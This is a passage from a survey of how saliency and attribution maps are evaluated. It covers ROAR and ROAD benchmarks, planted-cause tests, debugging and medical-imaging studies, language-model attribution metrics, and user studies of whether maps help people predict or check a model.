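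When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on the altered images still reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike the original training data, not from lost information.

They compared the saliency methods with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. Besides ImageNet, they used photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and of dishes (Food-101). These are the accuracies after removing the top 90% of pixels:

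| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

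The three basic methods did worse than random here, and when smaller shares of pixels were removed, they beat it only occasionally and slightly. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. On Birdsnap, networks still scored 65.0% without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest, almost as much as with whole images. The two best performers, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, also start from gradients of noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

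Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the basic methods do find something, even though they scored worse than random. Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. On Birdsnap, networks that saw only the 10% of pixels with the highest gradients reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for a random 10%. Networks that saw only the *lowest*-ranked 10% did almost as well, at 56.1%. Both ends of the ranking seem to matter because pixels were ranked by signed score, so those that counted strongly against the class came last and ROAR left them in place. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which removes the signs, all three basic methods moved slightly ahead of random. The much larger gains also required averaging over noisy copies, and they could not explain why. They noticed that the two best methods tended to remove whole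 objects.

### The wrong network, and the shape of the holes

ROAR judges a map of one network by the performance of other networks. In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked how ROAR would handle a network that relies only on a telltale mark in the corner of each picture. A faithful map would highlight the corner. But once the corner is removed, a new network can learn to use the rest of the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks differ, but argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, whereas no fall may only mean that other pixels carry the same information.

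Their own demonstration on artificial data has this problem too. They generated examples with 16 features from a hidden signal $z$:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0$$

$\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, $d$ is a fixed random vector, and $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. Only those four features contain the signal, so Hooker and colleagues called the ranking that puts the other twelve first the worst possible one. Removing those twelve quickly lowered the trained linear model's accuracy, but they considered this drop an artifact of testing without retraining. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until they began removing the informative features.

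But the trained model does use the twelve features. The best linear weights for these data are proportional to

$$a-\frac{d^{T}a}{\|d\|^2+0.01}\,d$$

and the second term is generally not zero for features 5 to 16. The model uses them to estimate the shared noise $\eta$ and subtract it, which makes them suppressor variables. Removing them really does break this model, while a retrained one learns to cancel the noise using the other four. In this example ROAR gives the right answer about the data and the wrong one about the model.

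Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another leak. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, but the hole it leaves is on the left or the right too, so a retrained network can read the answer off the hole. They wrote the information about the label $C$ in an altered image $x'$, with $M$ for the mask of removed pixels, as

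$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can offset the second, but it vanishes when the image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they are all the same colour.

A mask's shape can leak a lot of information about an image's class. When Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values, some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images. A random mask's shape doesn't reveal the class, so random rankings had an advantage in ROAR that was unrelated to their quality.

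Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to see. Previously, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first had given unrelated rankings of eight methods (correlation −0.01). With the new filling and retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining now hardly changed the rankings, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to evaluate a method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

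The ranking of methods changed as well. When the most important pixels in CIFAR-10 images were removed first, the Integrated Gradients variant with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked last of four under the old filling and first under the new one. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad variants ranked third and fourth under the new filling. This is only one small dataset, but ROAR's ranking of these methods evidently depends on how the experimenter fills in the removed pixels.

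### A preference for blobs

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, and asked for a test. Later results were consistent with this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, because retraining for eight methods on ImageNet required too much computation. Grad-CAM was among the best-scoring methods, along with two of the paper's own.

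Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the bias with two rankings that ignore the network. One removes random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On a collection of bird photographs, removing half of each image as scattered pixels left 71.0% accuracy, while removing half as a rectangle left 28.2%. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62.0% for scattered pixels and 5.3% for a rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered ones destroys little information, but a rectangle may cover the bird. A meaningless map can therefore get a high score if its highlights are clustered.

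They also blurred real saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A score can rise even when the maps lose information about the network. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of pixel 1. Suppose also that a method ranks pixel 1 first for some networks and pixel 2 first for others. Replacing its maps with a fixed one that always ranks pixel 1 first removes all information about the networks, but ROAR gives the fixed map a perfect score because removing pixel 1 removes the label.

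The blurring result is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the rectangle result. Averaging neighbouring values can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information to it, so some blurred maps may really locate the important region better. This defence doesn't apply to a random rectangle. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score, but don't advise abandoning the benchmark.

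### Planting the cause

Other researchers decided in advance what the network should depend on. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten scenes, across 100,000 images labelled with both object and scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects showed that they mattered far more to the object network, whose accuracy dropped to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%.

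A good method should reflect that difference, and Yang and Kim measured it in three ways:

- **Model contrast** is how much more importance the object gets in the object network than in the scene network.
- **Input dependence** is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less importance than the background it covers.
- **Input independence** uses a dog-shaped patch, adjusted until adding it leaves the network's outputs nearly unchanged. The measure is the share of images in which the importance of that region changes by less than 10%.

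This design needs no retraining after the maps are made, and it assumes only which of two things matters more, not how much either matters. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The plain gradient did well on both input measures but had low model contrast, so Yang and Kim concluded that the choice of method should depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation maps still showed the edges of the dog even as Yang and Kim made the dog less useful to the network.

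Most methods gave the neutral dog much more importance in over 80% of the images, which Yang and Kim called alarming. But an unchanged output doesn't mean that the network ignores the patch. For example, if $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ and a patch raises both inputs from 0 to 5, the output stays at 0 because the two effects cancel. Input times gradient gives 5 and −5, which is a fair account, but Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so their measure would record a false alarm. The gradient alone would pass because the patch doesn't change it. The measure may therefore penalize some methods for showing real influences.

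In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets so that the correct attribution would be known. If the labels no longer follow from the original picture but do follow from an added mark, a network that predicts them well must be using the mark. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (passages that a model selects and then predicts from) and found several deficiencies in these methods. They meant this as a test for a method to pass before it is used on real data.

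A method that fails on a simple planted cause will probably fail on harder ones. But Yang and Kim acknowledge that passing a planted test doesn't guarantee a correct map of a natural photograph, where the causes may be many, faint and hard to separate.

### Which bugs can a map reveal?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) examined which bugs in a model a developer could find with a saliency map. It grouped bugs by source. Training data can contain misleading backgrounds or wrong labels, a coding error can reset a model's weights, and a user can give the finished model images unlike those it was trained on. The study tried fifteen attribution methods on examples of each type of bug.

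In the misleading-background test, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified backgrounds containing no animal with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. Maps from thirteen methods highlighted the backgrounds, scoring between 0.44 and 0.70 on SSIM against an ideal map with all the importance on the background. The other two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had performed best on the ROAR benchmark.

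Every method had an SSIM of at least 0.78 against a more lenient reference, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But this reference weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so the score partly compares each method with itself. VarGrad's maps of clothing pictures also scored at least 0.87 across networks that had learned entirely different tasks, so a high SSIM evidently means little for VarGrad.

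The maps were much less useful to a developer looking for mislabelled training images. The map for a given image hardly differed between a network trained with the right label for it and one trained with the wrong label (SSIM from 0.73 to 0.99). This may not be a flaw in the maps, since a single label might barely affect what the network computes. The test with reset weights repeated the familiar result that Guided Backpropagation and related methods hardly respond to a network's upper layers.

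Similarity measures gave conflicting results on unfamiliar images. For images of clothing, gradient maps from a clothing classifier and a digit classifier had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001. The digit classifier's map of a shirt looked reasonable to the eye.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, but ratings of the background-reliant model varied widely and some people still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the models with the other bugs, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out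 that people who can't check the answers might rely on the maps more.

### Causes that nobody suspects

The experimenters in these tests knew where to look, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a test for the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three cues (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images for a single class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of predictions switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

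When the test images contained a cue that the experimenters already knew, attribution maps identified the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur, which has no obvious location or outline. The maps also marked a cue in networks that did not use it. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found the methods ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

For unknown cues, they compared maps of ordinary images from a spurious network with those from a normal one. If the two look alike, a developer who has only ordinary images gets no warning. None of the methods gave a conclusive warning. This is convincing evidence that the maps are of little use for finding unknown cues, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. The network can't rely on a tag when the X-ray has none, so a faithful map of that X-ray may look normal. The developer needs an image that contains the cue, and a saliency map can't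 supply one.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, produced similar results. Only some participants were warned that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, predictions alone, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Only TCAV helped people detect the fault, and only when they had been warned and the cue was visible. TCAV has an advantage in this case because a user who suspects a particular cue can test for it directly. Kim, who co-wrote the study, had led the work on TCAV.

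*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that the measures in this test are hard to compare between kinds of explanation. It proposes a common score based on how much information an explanation contains about whether the network is spurious. By that score, explanations often contain substantial information about the hidden cue, though often in a form that people can't perceive. The two results are compatible, because a program might detect the difference between the maps of a normal and a spurious network even if the heatmaps look similar to a developer. But such a program would need examples from both kinds of network, and a developer with one suspect model has neither a label for it nor a clean version to compare it with. The safety researcher Stephen Casper and colleagues later ran a similar test with planted triggers.

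### Radiologists' outlines

In medicine, experts can mark the disease on an image, so researchers can compare a saliency map with their markings. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. It scored the overlap with experts' markings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, against 0.404 for a network trained to outline them. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, against 0.596 for a network trained to draw boxes. The study also ran the weight test, which five of the eight methods failed on the collapsed-lung collection and two failed on the pneumonia collection.

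*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists as well as with a reference outline, to account for disagreement among experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating disease. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. One would expect this from Grad-CAM, because its grid is so coarse that a small lesion may fill less than one cell.

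These results are a good reason not to use a saliency map to show a doctor where the disease is. They are much weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a faithful map marks whatever the classifier used, such as the snow in the wolf example. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image, and a faithful map of it would not match a radiologist's outline. The comparison with specially trained networks is weak evidence too, because those networks learned where experts draw their outlines, while the classifier only had to get the diagnosis right. Low overlap can mean a bad map, a classifier that uses the wrong evidence, or a classifier that needs only a small part of the abnormality. The weight test in Arun and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence against the maps.

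### Toolkits and the disagreement problem

As tests multiplied, researchers began to package them into toolkits. In 2022, Hedström and colleagues released Quantus, which groups metrics, including ROAD, under headings such as faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity and randomization. The same year, Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released OpenXAI, which adds ready-made models, datasets and public leaderboards, along with synthetic data for which the important features are known. The toolkits made it easy to run a dozen metrics where earlier papers had run one, but did not settle which metric should count.

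The methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, most of whom said they regularly got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and found that disagreement was common. Their measures included how many top features two methods share and whether the methods agree on the order and signs of those features. Practitioners mostly resolved these conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

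Two saliency methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,3)$, the gradient is $(2,1)$, which ranks $x_1$ first, while input times gradient is $(2,3)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in each input, and the product describes how much each input adds to the output. This disagreement is harmless to a user who knows which of these they want. The practitioners had asked for "the important features", which could mean either, and in a deep network nobody can check the answer by reading the formula.

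Disagreement between metrics is harder to dismiss, since metrics are supposed to settle which method is better. Rong and colleagues cite earlier work by Tomsett and others that found low agreement among removal tests meant to measure the same thing. They add that full agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be good at finding relevant pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings also change with the model, the dataset and the details of the test, and proposed Meta-Rank, which combines rankings from many settings. The combined ranking is less sensitive to any one arbitrary choice, but it will still favor blobs if most of the tests do.

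### The same tests on language models

Recent benchmarks for language models mostly adapt the removal test, using words instead of pixels, and they have the same problems. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence from the prompt through the model's intermediate text to its answer. On two question-answering datasets, with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the method beat the direct attribution it builds on in 40 of 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. But both metrics require altering the prompt and rerunning the same model, so part of the measured effect may come from prompts that no longer read like normal text.

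A language model can also produce its output without the passage that a test removes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the source sentences that each method had selected and checked whether the model could still support its original statement. Removing them had a limited effect for every method, because the model could produce plausible text from what it had memorized in training. ROAR has the same problem with redundant information, but here the redundant information is in the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt can't remove it. The same evaluation found that methods based on matching words did well on one similarity measure simply because they picked sentences with the same words as the output.

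The amount of text that a test removes can also favour one method. Some metrics keep each word with a probability that depends on its score, so a method whose scores average 0.8 keeps far more of the prompt than one whose scores average 0.2, regardless of which ranks the words better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text. The corrected metrics still favour different methods, because some maps pick out a few words that are enough to produce the answer and others cover everything that contributes to it.

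*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the model to suit the test. It defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking words, and sets two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have encountered such altered inputs in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people want to know about large ones. Ordinary deletion tests fail the second. Training the model on masked text from the start prepares it for altered inputs, as ROAR's retraining does, but without switching to a different model for the evaluation. However, the definition covers only models trained this way, and a map that is faithful about masking single words may still be wrong about what happens when a user rewrites the sentence.

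## User studies: do saliency maps help people?

Researchers can run every benchmark for saliency maps without showing a map to anyone. From 2017 onwards, some tested the maps on people, as explainable AI's own aims required. They gave maps to some people but not others and compared how well each group predicted a model's behavior or used the model. In the talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Been Kim described the goal of interpretability as understanding a model well enough for some purpose, rather than completely. By that standard, even a crude map could be a success. Maps helped in some studies but more often made little difference.

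### What participants do

In a prediction task, people see how a model behaved on some examples and then guess its output for a new input. A model is *simulatable* if they can do this well. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits DARPA's explainable AI program with formalizing the idea. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions. In forward simulation, people guess the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and an explanation, then guess the output for an edited copy of that input. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) applied the counterfactual version to images, asking people how a classifier would respond to a new selection of patches from a photograph.

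Other studies show people the model's answer and ask whether it is right, or let them use it when answering the question themselves. The easiest design is to ask people how much they trust the model, as in the LIME and Grad-CAM papers. But a person who believes every answer will report high trust even without understanding the model. Better understanding can also lower trust, as it should for the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow.

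### Predicting the model

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested how well people could predict the performance and answers of a model that answers questions about photographs. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test.

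Telling workers the model's actual result after each practice guess raised their test accuracy from 63% to 76% at predicting failures and from 21% to 51% at predicting exact answers. Adding an explanation to this feedback did not significantly improve their accuracy. The explanations were Grad-CAM maps, the model's own attention maps and a chart of its confidence in its top five answers.

Only 14 participants per task saw each explanation, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues followed up with 280 workers in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). They also tried giving explanations only during practice, or only during the test to people who had received no feedback, and still found no significant difference.

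The Grad-CAM maps did contain information about the model's failures. A small network predicted failures with 65% accuracy from the question and image features, and with 73% accuracy when the Grad-CAM map replaced the image features. But the network had tens of thousands of training examples, while people had 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

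Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a benefit. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, all participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half also saw LRP saliency maps of those 12. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Showing the network's classification scores had no significant effect.

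Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%. They predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs (84% of the features they mentioned, against 55% without maps). Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that this draws attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the network but have no location to highlight.

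Hase and Bansal used text and tabular data instead of images. Their 32 participants, all students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted how models would classify film reviews or people's incomes. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants who simply guessed the true label would match the model only half the time.

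LIME raised users' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, with a margin of error of about 9, but by only 1 point on reviews. Prototype explanations, which compare the input with a typical case, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the study's other results was statistically significant. The study reported 20 such estimates, and one in 20 would cross the usual significance threshold by chance, so both successes need replication.

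One of their failures shows why a list of important words may not help people predict a model. The model gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". Hase and Bansal's software changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME's scores for the original words were all below 0.04 in size, added to a baseline of 0.91. LIME estimated that removing all three words would still leave the probability of a positive rating above 0.8. The scores covered only words in the original review, so they gave no information about the effect of "devoid".

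### Making decisions and catching errors

People may not need to predict a model to use it well. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas ran a randomized trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some participants saw the model's guess, and some of those also saw a heatmap. The heatmap was either an Integrated Gradients map of the same model, a map of another model trained to rely on the background, or random blobs. The predictions always came from the same good model, so the trial could separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction.

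| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and prediction | 8.4 |
| Also the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Also a map of the background-reliant model | 8.5 |
| Also a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI named "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

The prediction helped, but no map had a significant further effect. With about 83 people per group, the trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but can't exclude a benefit of a few months. The maps also showed absolute values, so people could see that the network used a wrinkle but not whether the wrinkle raised or lowered its estimate. The trial was therefore a weak test of what Integrated Gradients can offer, though a fair test of the heatmaps that people usually get.

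Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. As a control, another group saw heatmaps from an object detector that marks whatever stands out in a photograph, without using the classifier.

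| Added to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. But the study used an unusual mix of images. The classifier got a third of them right, a third wrong, and a third wrong because of a deliberate attack. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

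Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unattacked images in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that automatically accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. People with the object detector's heatmaps also beat the automatic rule by at least 6 points, so some of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier. On dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, while people with similar photographs did slightly better.

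In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly using pictures of birds that a non-expert would struggle to identify. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, a difference of only about 5 points. On ImageNet, the difference was about 16 points.

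Another task showed people four explanations of the same image, each for a different class, and asked them to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the classifier was wrong, people could still identify the class it had predicted 53.6% of the time. So the maps gave people some information about what the classifier predicted, as a faithful map should, but almost none about whether the prediction was correct.

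### Trust without understanding

The same studies show that people's opinions of an explanation indicate little about its value. Participants in the age trial rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed, on a scale of 7. The model's own maps scored 5.37, and the random blobs, which avoided the face, still scored 4.71. One participant thought the model recognized faces poorly but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right. Chu and colleagues also measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's, and the faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake reviews, in which highlighting words increased trust in the predictions even when the words were random.

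Hase and Bansal compared ratings with performance. Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, then guessed the model's output on an edited input. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range could reflect a weak relationship, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of a test.

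People may still want explanations that don't help them. Participants in the *HIVE* study said they would give up a model with explanations only if the alternative were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. They also rated their understanding lower after seeing their scores.

Data scientists also tended to over-trust interpretability tools, according to Jude's (2020) summary of *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020). The study looked at their use of SHAP and of a tool for generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six practitioners, watched 11 others work with the tools and surveyed 197. The result is worrying for explainable AI because data scientists are supposed to catch a model's problems before anyone else relies on it. But the study didn't test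 image heatmaps, and observing people at work doesn't measure how they would have done without the tools.

### Where maps helped, and why

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence in favour of saliency maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people for three prediction tasks and analysed the roughly 720 who passed their attention checks, about 30 per condition in each task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images alongside the model's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output on seven new images. The test images had no maps, because a map could give away the prediction and make people seem to understand the model when they didn't.

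The score for a method after $K$ training images is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who trained with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ that of a person who trained on the same images without maps. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. These are the scores over all three rounds, with an asterisk where the improvement was statistically significant:

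| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. By the second round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its output 86% of the time, compared with 66% for people without maps. The control map did not help, so the benefit came from information about the model, not from simply having a heatmap. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' user study, in which gradient maps made people less willing to recommend a dog classifier that relied on backgrounds.

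No method helped with the foxes, a pair of ImageNet classes that the network often confused. Task difficulty doesn't explain when maps help. Maps helped with the leaves, which came from two plant families that an untrained person can't easily tell apart, but heatmaps didn't help with dog breeds, which are also hard for most people.

Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps fail when people need to know what the model sees and not just where. If the model uses snow, highlighting the snow is enough. But if it tells two kinds of fox apart by their ears, highlighting the ears doesn't show whether it uses their shape, size or colour. To test this, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped.

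This account is plausible, and it fits the age trial too, since people already know to look at the face. But the correlation covers six methods on only three tasks, and the fox task differed from the others in more than visual similarity. *HIVE* also found that people did better with Grad-CAM on birds than on ImageNet, where the classes are easier to tell apart. It used a different task, with four maps of the same image side by side, so the disagreement could come from the design.

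People often learned more from examples of the model's behaviour than from maps. In the question-answering study, feedback on 50 examples more than doubled people's accuracy at guessing the model's exact answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that people can spot an error by comparing the image with similar photographs retrieved for them. When one classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the real lorikeets shown next to it had an obviously different pattern. With dog breeds, the retrieved photographs often looked almost identical to the dog being classified, so they could mislead people too.

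The form of the examples also matters. Chandrasekaran and colleagues grouped practice photographs that had received the same answer. People guessed the answer correctly more often for groups (69%) than for single photographs (49%), but then did worse on the single photographs in the test (42% against 51%). In *HIVE*, two systems that explain a prediction by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images did worse on birds than Grad-CAM. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the strength of each match and grouped the comparisons by class, although many of these systems do not reach decisions that way. *HIVE*'s designers had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming.

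There is too little evidence to say whether expertise changes the results. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet study with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. Lay users had scored 72.6% and 76.1% respectively. There is no sign here that experts get more from heatmaps, but the groups were too small to be conclusive, and no experts were tested without an explanation. Knowing the particular model may matter more than knowing the method. In an informal trial by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a researcher on visual question answering predicted 80% of the model's successes and failures, and another computer-vision researcher predicted 60%.

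### Automatic scores and human benefit

Developers could skip user studies if automatic scores predicted how much a saliency map helps people. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with three common measures of how well a heatmap matches the box that people draw around an object. The measures' correlation with users' accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between similar measures and people's confidence in a prediction.

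These comparisons concern location, not faithfulness. In both experiments people could usually see the object without help, so a map that marked it accurately gave them no new information. Colin and colleagues tested whether a supposed measure of faithfulness, the fall in the class score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, predicted which maps helped people. It did not, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Some of the methods that helped least on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best faithfulness scores.

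Colin and colleagues conclude that making saliency maps more faithful does not by itself make them more useful. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because deletion scores may be a poor guide to faithfulness as well as to usefulness. It is a good reason to stop choosing explanations for users by deletion score, but it doesn't show that an unfaithful map would help them just as much.

### Why helping people does not prove faithfulness

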